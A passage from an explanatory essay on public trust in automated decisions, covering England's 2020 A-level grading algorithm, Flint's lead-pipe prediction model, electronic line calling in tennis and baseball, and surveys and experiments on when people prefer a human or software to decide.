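In England in 2020, the public turned against an automated decision within days, whereas Robodebt and the Dutch scandal took years to become public. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that largely determine university places.

Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, Ofqual's model ignored the teachers' grades. It predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get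 one, however good she was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. This helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

On 13 August 2020, A-level pupils in England received grades calculated by an algorithm. About 39 percent of the grades, some 280,000, were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry, chanting obscenities about the algorithm. Many of them objected that the grade reflected their school's past results and not their own work. Four days later the government gave way and let pupils keep the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of grades at A or above rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent.

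The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the model kept the distribution of grades similar to earlier years, as the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to do in March. Any method that followed this direction had to lower many of the grades teachers had assigned. A panel of examiners with the teachers' rankings and a quota for each school would have given the same physicist the same grade.

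Examiners in England had made a related adjustment for years. In a normal summer they set the grade boundaries after marking the papers, partly to keep national results from drifting, and few pupils think about this. A pupil who misses an A by two marks believes she fell short in the exam. In 2020 there was no exam, so pupils could see only the adjustment, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had published a 319-page description of it. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever find the adjustment acceptable.

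The pupils were also partly right about accuracy, because a model can get a school's overall results about right and still give many individuals the wrong grade, especially those unlike earlier pupils at their school. Teachers' grades took account of the individual, but overall they were too high to be a believable prediction of exam results.

### Lead pipes in Flint

People sometimes question automated decisions even when the decisions are good, so better software is not a complete remedy. The usual example is Flint, Michigan, where the city stopped using a model that worked.

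In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the local river to save money. Officials did not treat the water properly, and lead from old pipes leached into the water in people's homes. The pipes had to be found before they could be replaced, but the city's records, which included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, were unreliable. *ActiveRemediation* (Jacob Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports a comparison in which about a quarter of the lines recorded as copper were not copper all the way.

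Abernethy and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated how likely a home was to have hazardous pipes from its age, value, location and other data. Crews dug where the probability was high, and each result went back into the model. One measure of such a model is how often it ranks a random home with hazardous pipes above a random home without them. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers reported a score of nearly 0.92.

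*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), an Atlantic article republished by Route Fifty, reports that crews inspected 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70 percent. The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, its crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15 percent.

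Some decline was likely anyway, since earlier crews had worked where lead was most common and the city had fewer lead pipes than people first thought. But the 2018 crews also dug in the wrong places. Between January and August they made 163 excavations in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found lead in 156. In the Second Ward they made 1,220 and found lead in 46.

Residents had complained to the mayor, Karen Weaver, that crews worked on a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. City officials did not want to explain to a council member why their district had no work, so AECOM spread its crews across the city. Weaver later ordered the crews to dig at every house on the selected blocks. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said officials would otherwise have had to ask people to trust a computer model, and "the citizens are just not going to trust that".

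Community pressure only partly explains why the city stopped using the model. AECOM signed its contract almost three months late and never overlapped with the previous team. One of the model's builders emailed AECOM's Wong five times and got no reply. Wong said the firm had received only a map, while the researchers said they had offered scores for every address. Bridge Michigan reported that the city's reasons for dropping the researchers' help "remain unknown". It seems likely that the model was lost in a bad handover and that politics then made it hard to bring back.

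A court settlement in March 2019 required Flint to use the model again, according to BlueConduit, the company the model's builders founded. That year, crews found hazardous pipes at 64 percent of the homes on the priority list and 3 percent of the homes off it. BlueConduit has an interest in these figures, which it took from a local news report, but they fit the ward results from the year before. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) describes a different Flint model that did worse. Its developer checked it against 26,750 excavations, and it scored only 0.6 at identifying lead before he changed the method.

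Residents distrusted being passed over and being told that their pipes were safe by a city that had let them drink contaminated water. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they had examined the model and found it inaccurate. Even if the model is right that 100 homes each have a 4 percent chance of lead, about four of those families have lead pipes and don't know it, so any one family would reasonably prefer to have its yard dug up and the pipes checked. But people in the Fifth Ward waited longer while crews dug up copper pipes elsewhere.

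A human planner would have had the same trouble. Before the model existed, the program's staff also worked on some houses and skipped the ones next door, because they chose homes by the building's age and by whether young children or old people lived there. Some residents distrusted the crews as much as any computer. Years later, when the work was nearly complete, Jacksonville Free Press' *Flint's Water Crisis Nears a Technical End* reported that about 2,500 homes had not been excavated because the residents had refused or had not responded.

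### Line judges and umpires

In sport, it is easier to separate a wish for correct decisions from a wish for a person to make them, because there is a right answer to whether a tennis ball touched the line. By contrast, it is hard to say what grade a pupil deserved for an exam she never sat.

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its roughly 300 line judges with cameras and recorded voices. Players had been able to challenge a human call and have the cameras settle it, but now there was no human call to challenge. Two leading British players, Jack Draper and Emma Raducanu, said they doubted some of the decisions. The club defended the system's accuracy.

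In the fourth round, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball that was plainly out, and the system did not call it out. The umpire stopped play and, after a telephone call, ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game. The club apologised and said an operator had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake. It then changed the system so that operators could no longer do this during a match.

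Pavlyuchenkova's complaint was partly about accuracy, because she had lost a point that was hers. But she also complained about the umpire, who told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out. She thought it was his job to make that call. Line judges missed balls too, probably more over a fortnight than the electronic system, but someone on court would have noticed if a line judge had been absent for most of a game.

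Since 2026, Major League Baseball has let players appeal ball and strike calls to a camera system. A human umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. In a trial during spring training in 2025, players won just over half of their challenges.

The league could have let the cameras call every pitch, as it had tried in the minor leagues, and had fewer wrong calls. Its commissioner, Rob Manfred, said that players strongly preferred challenges. Some of that preference has little to do with wanting a human umpire. Catchers are paid partly for their skill at catching a doubtful pitch so that it looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. Still, the players had seen both systems and preferred to keep an umpire they knew was wrong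 fairly often, as long as they could correct him when it mattered.

Automation also made the league define the strike zone in numbers. The rulebook defines the top and bottom of the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees as he prepares to swing. Umpires had interpreted this in their own ways, and tended to be more lenient towards whichever player was behind in the count. For the camera system, the league set the top at 53.5 percent of the batter's height and the bottom at 27 percent. Players who could once argue only with the umpire can now argue about whether 27 percent is too low.

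### Whether distrust spreads

A failure like Robodebt gives people reason to distrust the agency responsible. It may also make them doubt unrelated systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) with 13 experiments and 3,724 people. Most of the experiments were about American public services.

In one experiment, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to make calculation errors. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found gaps of about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who had worked or trained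 in technology. They call the effect algorithmic transference.

The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all alike. In another experiment, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference. When the researchers told participants that the failed algorithm belonged to a varied group, the gap disappeared. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people just dislike algorithms, because people who dislike them should expect failure however varied the algorithms are.

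The effect is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and participants gave their ratings right after reading about a failure. The comparison is also slightly biased against the algorithm. A clerk in Kentucky has no connection with a clerk in Arkansas, but the realistic alternative to a benefits algorithm is an office of clerks who share a manual and managers. If participants had read that an office had made thousands of wrong cuts, they might have been as suspicious of the office in the next state. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies get their systems from many suppliers or build their own, so one system's failure is usually weak evidence about another. Suspicion is sensible, though, when two states buy the same product.

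The kind of mistake may matter too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so concluded too much when an AI failed at something easy. An umpire who missed a ball as far out as Kartal's would probably be poor in general, but a camera system that missed it because somebody had switched it off may be excellent for the rest of the tournament.

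These experiments mostly concern what people expect of the next algorithm rather than whether they trust the government, but Longoni and colleagues warn that faulty systems could reduce both trust in government and people's willingness to apply for public services. *Fiduciary Responsibility* (Shannon Harper and Weber, 2023) starts from the institution instead. It draws on a sociological theory that people accept a risky technology if they believe the institution in charge of it is competent and will act with integrity. On this view, distrust of an institution can spread to its software, as well as the reverse. The position paper does not test this idea on automated decisions, but it describes Flint better than algorithmic transference does, because residents there had lost trust in the water system before anyone built a model, not after hearing about a failed algorithm in another city.

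That kind of distrust is slow to repair, whatever the software does. A worker at Flint's water plant told Northeastern University's *The People* that many residents still do not trust the plant. He said a few who had not trusted it at all changed their minds after he tested their water four or five times in a year.

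## What people say they want from a human

The Flint worker who won a few residents' trust by testing their water made no decisions about their pipes. People may value dealing with a person even if that person isn't the one deciding, so when a survey finds that most people want a human, it may be unclear what they want the human to do.

The unemployment claimant who was $200 short of the threshold could want any of three things. She might want an official to read her file and decide the claim before the agency sends its letter. She might accept a refusal from software if she could ask for a review by an official with the power to change it. Or she might want someone to answer the phone, listen to her and explain the letter, even if that person can't change the result.

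An agency can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. An official can decide claims from the files without ever speaking to a claimant, and a helpful person in a call centre may be unable to change a decision. The demands also differ in workload. If a state handles 100,000 claims a year and 5 percent of claimants ask for a review, having a person decide every claim requires 100,000 human decisions, while having a person review claims on request requires 5,000.

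### A human who decides

The most direct evidence on the first demand is a survey reported in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Researchers asked 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision. Rutgers researchers had found almost the same in New Jersey the year before, when 7 to 9 percent said AI should make such decisions (ROI-NJ, *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J*, 2025).

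Between 45 and 54 percent of the national sample, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it. They would presumably object even if an official read the file, considered an AI score and then made her own decision. Another 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring, and 26 percent with parole, as long as it did not make the final decision. In total, between 79 and 88 percent want a human to make the final decision on hiring, but they disagree about whether that human may use AI.

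The Rutgers researchers used a nonprobability sample, in which a market research company recruited respondents online instead of drawing people at random. They weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, region and several other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater liking for technology among people who fill in online surveys.

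The Pew Research Center asked a more detailed question about health care in a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Pew selects its panel at random, but this method has its own weakness, because most people decline to take part. The cumulative response rate was 3 percent (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). For each of eight tasks, people could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. For translating for a patient, 26 percent accepted AI alone, 52 percent wanted the human review and 12 percent wanted no AI. For deciding insurance claims, only 5 percent accepted AI alone and 46 percent wanted no AI.

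Pew's middle option probably belongs with the first demand, because the human looks at the case before the result takes effect. But "final review" can mean very different things. A reviewer who reads the claim and reaches her own view has made the decision. Bryan Driscoll describes insurers' doctors who spent about a second on each denial. That was also a final review of a sort, but few of the people who chose this option can have meant that.

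Offering a middle option also seems to change the result a good deal. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in March, 71 percent opposed using AI in decisions on health insurance claims, 67 percent in decisions on bank loans and 64 percent in job performance reviews, according to AI Directory (2026). The figure for insurance claims is 25 points higher than the share who wanted no AI in Pew's survey three months later. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. But many people who say they oppose AI in insurance decisions probably mean that they oppose it without a human checking, and Pew's survey let respondents say so.

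### A human who can review the decision

In April and May 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 American adults in which situations they wanted a legal right to deal with a human. Seventy-nine percent wanted that right when an AI "decides against you", according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). This situation comes closest to the second demand, since the software has already decided and the person has a right to a human only if the decision goes against her.

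The figure does not show that 79 percent would be satisfied with a review, because someone who wants a human to make the original decision could also want a second human to check it. The phrase also leaves unclear what the human must be able to do. Some respondents would be satisfied with a right to speak to an employee who reads out the reasons for a refusal, while others would expect the employee to be able to reverse the refusal.

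People can ask for a review only if they know that software was involved, and most want to be told. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76 percent said companies should disclose when they use it to make decisions about customers, and 77 percent said schools should disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6 percent disagreed with any of these. Pew Research Center found that at least eight in ten wanted a health care provider to tell them if it used AI to analyse scans, diagnose conditions or explain lab results. People agree much more about disclosure than about whether institutions should use AI at all, probably because disclosure takes little effort and suits people on both sides of that question.

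### A human to talk to

The other Johns Hopkins figures may not show support for human decision-makers. In the survey, 79 percent wanted a legal right to a human in medical and mental health care, 76 percent in legal proceedings, 74 percent in education and essential services, and 73 percent in government. The researchers' summary, quoted in The Independent, describes a right "to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm". Taken literally, that is the third demand, which a court could meet by having a clerk explain a ruling that software had made.

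The Johns Hopkins figures are good evidence that people want contact with a human, but weaker evidence that they want that human to decide. Respondents may well have meant both, since the person one talks to in a courtroom or a doctor's surgery is usually the person who decides, and people have little reason to separate the two. In a benefits office, however, the employee at the counter often has no influence over the claim.

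Pew's survey gives a better reason to think that the wish for contact is separate. People split almost evenly on whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would improve patients' health, with 37 percent expecting better results, 36 percent worse and 26 percent little difference. Yam and colleagues report that views on the relationship between patients and doctors were far more one-sided, with 47 percent expecting AI to make it worse and 10 percent expecting an improvement. So a good number of people must think that AI would leave patients no sicker, or even make them healthier, and still damage that relationship. This fits Anthony Giddens's idea that the doctor is a patient's access point to the health service.

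In *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, the polling firm Verasight asked Americans which health care tasks they would trust only a human provider to do. Most chose adjusting medicines, but most also chose emotional support, which is not a decision. A clinic that kept doctors for prescriptions but used a chatbot for emotional support would meet only one of these demands.

### People who use AI every day

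In the Johns Hopkins poll, demand for a human held across political parties and even among the respondents most positive about AI. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist who worked on the poll, said the team was surprised that daily users of AI, and people who view it positively, also wanted regulation. Rutgers similarly found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

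On other matters, daily AI users' answers differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question in a Morning Consult poll taken from 27 to 30 May 2026, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Of the daily users, 58 percent said they had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

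These findings are compatible because people can ignore software they consult, such as a chatbot they ask about a contract, but not software they are subject to, such as a model that their parole depends on. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-authored the Rutgers survey, similarly distinguishes using a tool from trusting it fully. Frequent use also doesn't seem to teach people much about the technology. Daily users correctly judged an average of 49 percent of twelve statements about AI, compared with 48 percent for all adults, although 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics.

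Adults under 30 were the age group most uncomfortable with the idea of their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, at 68 percent, compared with 57 percent of those aged 65 and over, according to Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*. The demand for a human is therefore unlikely to disappear simply because younger people, who are more used to computers, replace older ones.

### Differences between countries

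Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, so Americans' answers are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

The broadest recent comparison is about how governments should regulate AI, so it bears only indirectly on the demand for human decision-makers. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals for AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government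 or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered from how often people chose proposals that included it.

People in all seven countries supported regulation, most strongly in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred to have government in charge rather than the technology companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. These results don't show whether Brazilians or Indians would want a human to decide their benefit claims, but they do suggest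 that people in other countries don't all feel as strongly as Americans and Britons.

Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, asked a representative sample of 958 adults in the Netherlands to compare AI with human decision-makers. In contrast to the more recent American surveys, most respondents thought AI would be fairer. Respondents' reasons for their answers included emotions, AI's reliance on data and calculation, and the programmer's role.

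The Dutch result does not strictly contradict the American ones, because it concerns fairness, not who should decide. Someone can believe that software would treat applicants more equally and still want a person to hear their case. Helberger and colleagues argue that fairness has an emotional or relational side, and that automated judgements must respect people's possible need for human interaction. They also asked about professional decisions in general, without naming a court or a benefits office. The paper came out in 2020, before the current language models, and the parliamentary report on the childcare benefits scandal appeared only in December of that year, so the Dutch might answer differently now.

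### What the answers leave open

In all of these surveys, respondents could say they wanted a human decision-maker without having to pay for one or wait in a backlog like Nevada's. If a program could decide tomorrow and an official would take four months, some people who want a human would surely choose the program, particularly if they could appeal its decision.

PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor. It also reports that younger adults and people with lower incomes have used AI to fill gaps in their care. Yet in Pew's survey, only 22 percent of lower-income adults were comfortable with AI being part of their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 43 percent of higher-income adults (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). Some of the people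 who most want a human doctor may be using AI because they cannot easily see one.

The questions also give no error rate, so respondents have to assume one. A person who assumes that software makes twice as many mistakes as an official may want a human only because she wants fewer mistakes, and could change her mind if she learned that the official makes more. Experiments can test this by stating how well each performs. But Pew's figures suggest that accuracy is not the whole explanation. Sixty percent of adults were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, but only 36 percent expected such uses to make patients' health worse. At least 24 percent were therefore uncomfortable without expecting worse health. They may have been concerned about the relationship with the doctor, or about privacy, which 51 percent expected AI to worsen.

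Opinions of AI are also hard to separate from opinions of whoever is using it. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in health care, while only a quarter said the same of doctors. A woman who believes her insurer looks for excuses to refuse claims has good reason to oppose giving it a faster way to refuse them, but she might not be happier if the insurer's own staff decided. Many of the 46 percent who wanted no AI in claims decisions may be in her position.

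"AI" can mean almost any of the automated systems that institutions use. A person could sensibly accept a rule-based program and reject a language model, but most surveys use "AI" for both. Someone who says AI should have no part in lending may be picturing a chatbot, and may never have objected to the credit score her bank has used for years.

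## When people prefer a human and when they prefer software

Experiments can be more specific than surveys because researchers can describe the software, change one detail at a time and randomly assign people to read different versions. Any difference between the groups' answers should then come from that detail. Researchers have run hundreds of comparisons of how people react to software and to humans. People preferred the human in many of them and the software in others.

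### Aversion and appreciation

The preference for a human is usually called algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants in their experiments chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to rely on them, even when they were more accurate than the human's, because they had seen the model make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

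*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) explains that, strictly speaking, algorithm aversion means preferring a human even when there is evidence that the software performs at least as well. Someone who prefers a human because she expects the human to make fewer mistakes is not averse to algorithms in this sense. But many researchers use the term more loosely, for any experimental finding that people rate software as less fair or trustworthy than a human.

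Dietvorst and Logg were both studying software that people consult, so these results may not apply to someone who is subject to its decisions.

### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Because the studies use different questions and scales, researchers first convert each result to a common unit, usually Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average.

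Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, with an average d of -0.21. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average rating for AI would be about 0.3 points lower. A randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if people had no preference.

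This small difference is compatible with the Rutgers survey, in which fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision. If nearly everyone likes the human slightly better, nearly everyone will choose the human when asked which they want, even though their ratings of the two will barely differ.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They found smaller effects in studies closer to real situations, and almost no aversion in the most recent years, especially in judgements of the AI's competence. This is good evidence against treating algorithm aversion as a fixed feature of human psychology. It is weaker evidence about public decisions, because the researchers studied consumers, who can usually buy something else. They also found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management.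 People who come to see AI as competent may still want a human to decide.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why the results conflict. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer a human otherwise. They tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, using coders' ratings of how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI when both conditions held (average d = 0.27) and humans when either failed (average d = -0.50).

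According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They consider diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films personal, so they are reluctant to use AI for those tasks even though it does them at least as well as people.

The framework predicts averages better than particular cases. In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues divide tasks at the median rating. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed capable, they expect 80 percent of new studies to produce a d between -0.26 and 0.66. This implies that roughly three in ten such studies would have a negative d, meaning a preference for humans.

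The framework also doesn't specify who judges whether a task is personal. A claimant may see the comparison of their earnings with a $5,000 threshold as personal, even though it looks like an impersonal task that software does well and that people should therefore be happy to leave to a program. MIT Sloan makes the same point about hiring, where sorting résumés may seem impersonal to a recruiter but very personal to the applicants.

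*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People considered algorithmic personnel decisions less fair than human ones and trusted them less. They also thought worse of the organisation and were less inclined to pursue a job there. How strongly people reacted depended on the type of interaction and on how much the algorithm decided.

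Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement and the other about decisions supported by AI. People trusted the human version more in every field except investment, which is probably the least personal of the four. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had open personalities. None of the four fields involved a government agency deciding about a citizen, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about benefit claims or school places.

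The two large meta-analyses contradict each other on at least one point, how people respond to AI with a body. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other embodied AI, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The teams may have selected different studies or defined robots differently. Either way, their overall averages are more reliable than their explanations of what makes people more or less averse.

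### Four amounts of human involvement

Most of these experiments compare a human with a machine, but public agencies usually combine the two. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach therefore tested four arrangements on 1,598 Americans recruited from an online marketplace for paid tasks (*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, 2023).

Each participant read about only one arrangement, applied to three public decisions. In the policing scenario, the decision-maker predicts where in a city violent crime is likely, and in the school scenario, which applicants are likely to graduate. In the refugee scenario, the decision-maker predicts whether a refugee would find work in a particular place. Participants did not learn how any case turned out. They rated procedural fairness, meaning how fair they found the way of reaching the decision, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The average ratings were:

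| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human with software, who always does their own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human with software, who only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Software alone, which no human can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

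Every average is above 4, the midpoint, so on the whole people did not consider even software alone unfair. Software alone averaged a quarter of a point below a human alone, about a sixth of a standard deviation. People rated a human who uses software but always does their own analysis highest. This arrangement saves no work, since someone still has to examine every case.

Participants expected a human alone and software alone to be about equally accurate (rated 4.90 and 4.83), but still considered software alone less fair. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy, the fairness gap stayed about the same. Pew's figures on medicine also support this, but less directly. But people preferred the combination to a human alone partly because they expected the combination to make fewer mistakes.

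Overall, people rated a human who usually follows the software about as highly as a human working alone. The researchers conclude that the public may accept a fair amount of delegation. The finding could also worry anyone who hopes that public opinion will keep agencies honest, because the software determines most outcomes in this arrangement, as it would if a Nevada referee signed most drafts without checking them. In school admissions, however, participants rated this arrangement clearly below a human admissions board.

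In policing, however, participants rated an officer alone no higher than software alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

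*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which British participants read about a policing decision made by either an officer or an algorithm. They considered the decision less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm made it. The experiment took place a few months after the government abandoned A-level grades calculated by an algorithm, which may have made people more suspicious of algorithms. Participants who read that an algorithm's decision had been successful trusted the decision more, and this was associated with more support for police use of algorithms in general.

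Other research on public institutions finds that some people prefer software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020), in which students considered university admission by an algorithm fairer and less biased than admission by a committee. They also report that public employees studied by Nagtegaal (2021) considered software fairer for simple decisions about their own work, and a human fairer for complex decisions that are hard to put into numbers.

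### The same refusal with and without a signature

Refused applicants usually learn of the decision from a letter, and the letter may matter as much as who wrote it. Henning and Langenbach tested this on 4,250 people in Germany, in a follow-up study from the same Max Planck institute. Participants read about an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. They saw the authority's decision with either a human signature or a sentence saying the process was fully automated.

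The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some mentioned only the "applicable regulations", and some described the general criteria. The most specific letters explained how the criteria applied to the person. For example, one told the mother that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places, and another told her that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

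When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the automated decision about 0.58 points lower than the human one on a seven-point scale. With a specific reason, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. It became too small to distinguish from chance in the asylum and university scenarios, but not in the daycare scenario. Specific reasons also improved ratings of human decisions, but by less. An automated letter with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with none.

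This is close to the case of the official and the program that each refuse the unemployment claimant for being $200 short. If people react to a benefit refusal as they did to these letters, a sentence explaining that the claimant earned $4,800 and needed $5,000 would remove most, though perhaps not all, of the program's disadvantage.

A rule-based program can give that reason truthfully, but a complex statistical model may not be able to. The researchers wrote the reasons themselves instead of taking them from a working system. A better rating also does not mean that people understood more. Letters that only mentioned the applicable regulations did not explain the decision, yet they scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than letters with no reason. For human decisions on university admission, mentioning the regulations did about as well as giving a specific explanation.

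### Overseers and appeals

Laws and agencies often promise that a human will oversee automated decisions, but an experiment with 267 people found no sign that oversight makes those decisions seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), participants read that a bank had rejected a loan application. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the rejection, whether an employee oversaw the system and whether the applicant could contest the result. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, which made no difference.

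Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. An overseer had no detectable effect on either rating. In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to consider the process less consistent and more open to bias when an employee was involved.

The researchers tested two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could send new information to the original decision-maker, which in some versions was software alone. In the other, Kim could ask a different human to decide afresh on the same information. Both improved ratings, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. People may therefore care more about whether someone can object than about whether a human hears the objection. But even when Kim could appeal, participants tended to rate Kim's say as low.

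Human involvement may still matter despite this result. The bank employee checked only the system's low-confidence predictions, so Kim had no assurance that anyone had looked at the application. Yurrita and colleagues also used a fairly small sample, planned to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that a human who sometimes does their own analysis added only 0.2 points compared with software alone, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The loan experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

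Two years later, Yurrita and a partly different team did find an effect, in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers about a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. They then ran an experiment in which they showed 223 other people a similar system. Some read that it was fully automated, and others that the software only flagged suspicious rentals and a human made the final decision.

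People considered the version with a human more able, benevolent and honest, and those who saw more ability and honesty also considered the process fairer. On a scale from -3 to 3, the average rating for benevolence was -1.68 for software alone and -0.49 with a human. So even with a human deciding, people on average did not think the city cared about their interests. The researchers suspect this is because citizens can't switch to another provider, or because participants considered the city's warning letters too harsh.

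Yurrita and colleagues think the results differ mainly because of the human's role. The bank employee supervised a system that made decisions, while the city official made the decisions with the system's help. An earlier experiment, in which a human supervised every decision, had also found no effect. The explanation is plausible but untested, because no single experiment compared the two roles, and the experiments also differed in their questions and setting. It fits De Cremer and McGuire's finding, in *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead*, that employees implicitly believe humans should lead and algorithms should follow.

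### Reminders of human bias

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would judge the application and one where an AI system would. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 76.7 percent chose the manager.

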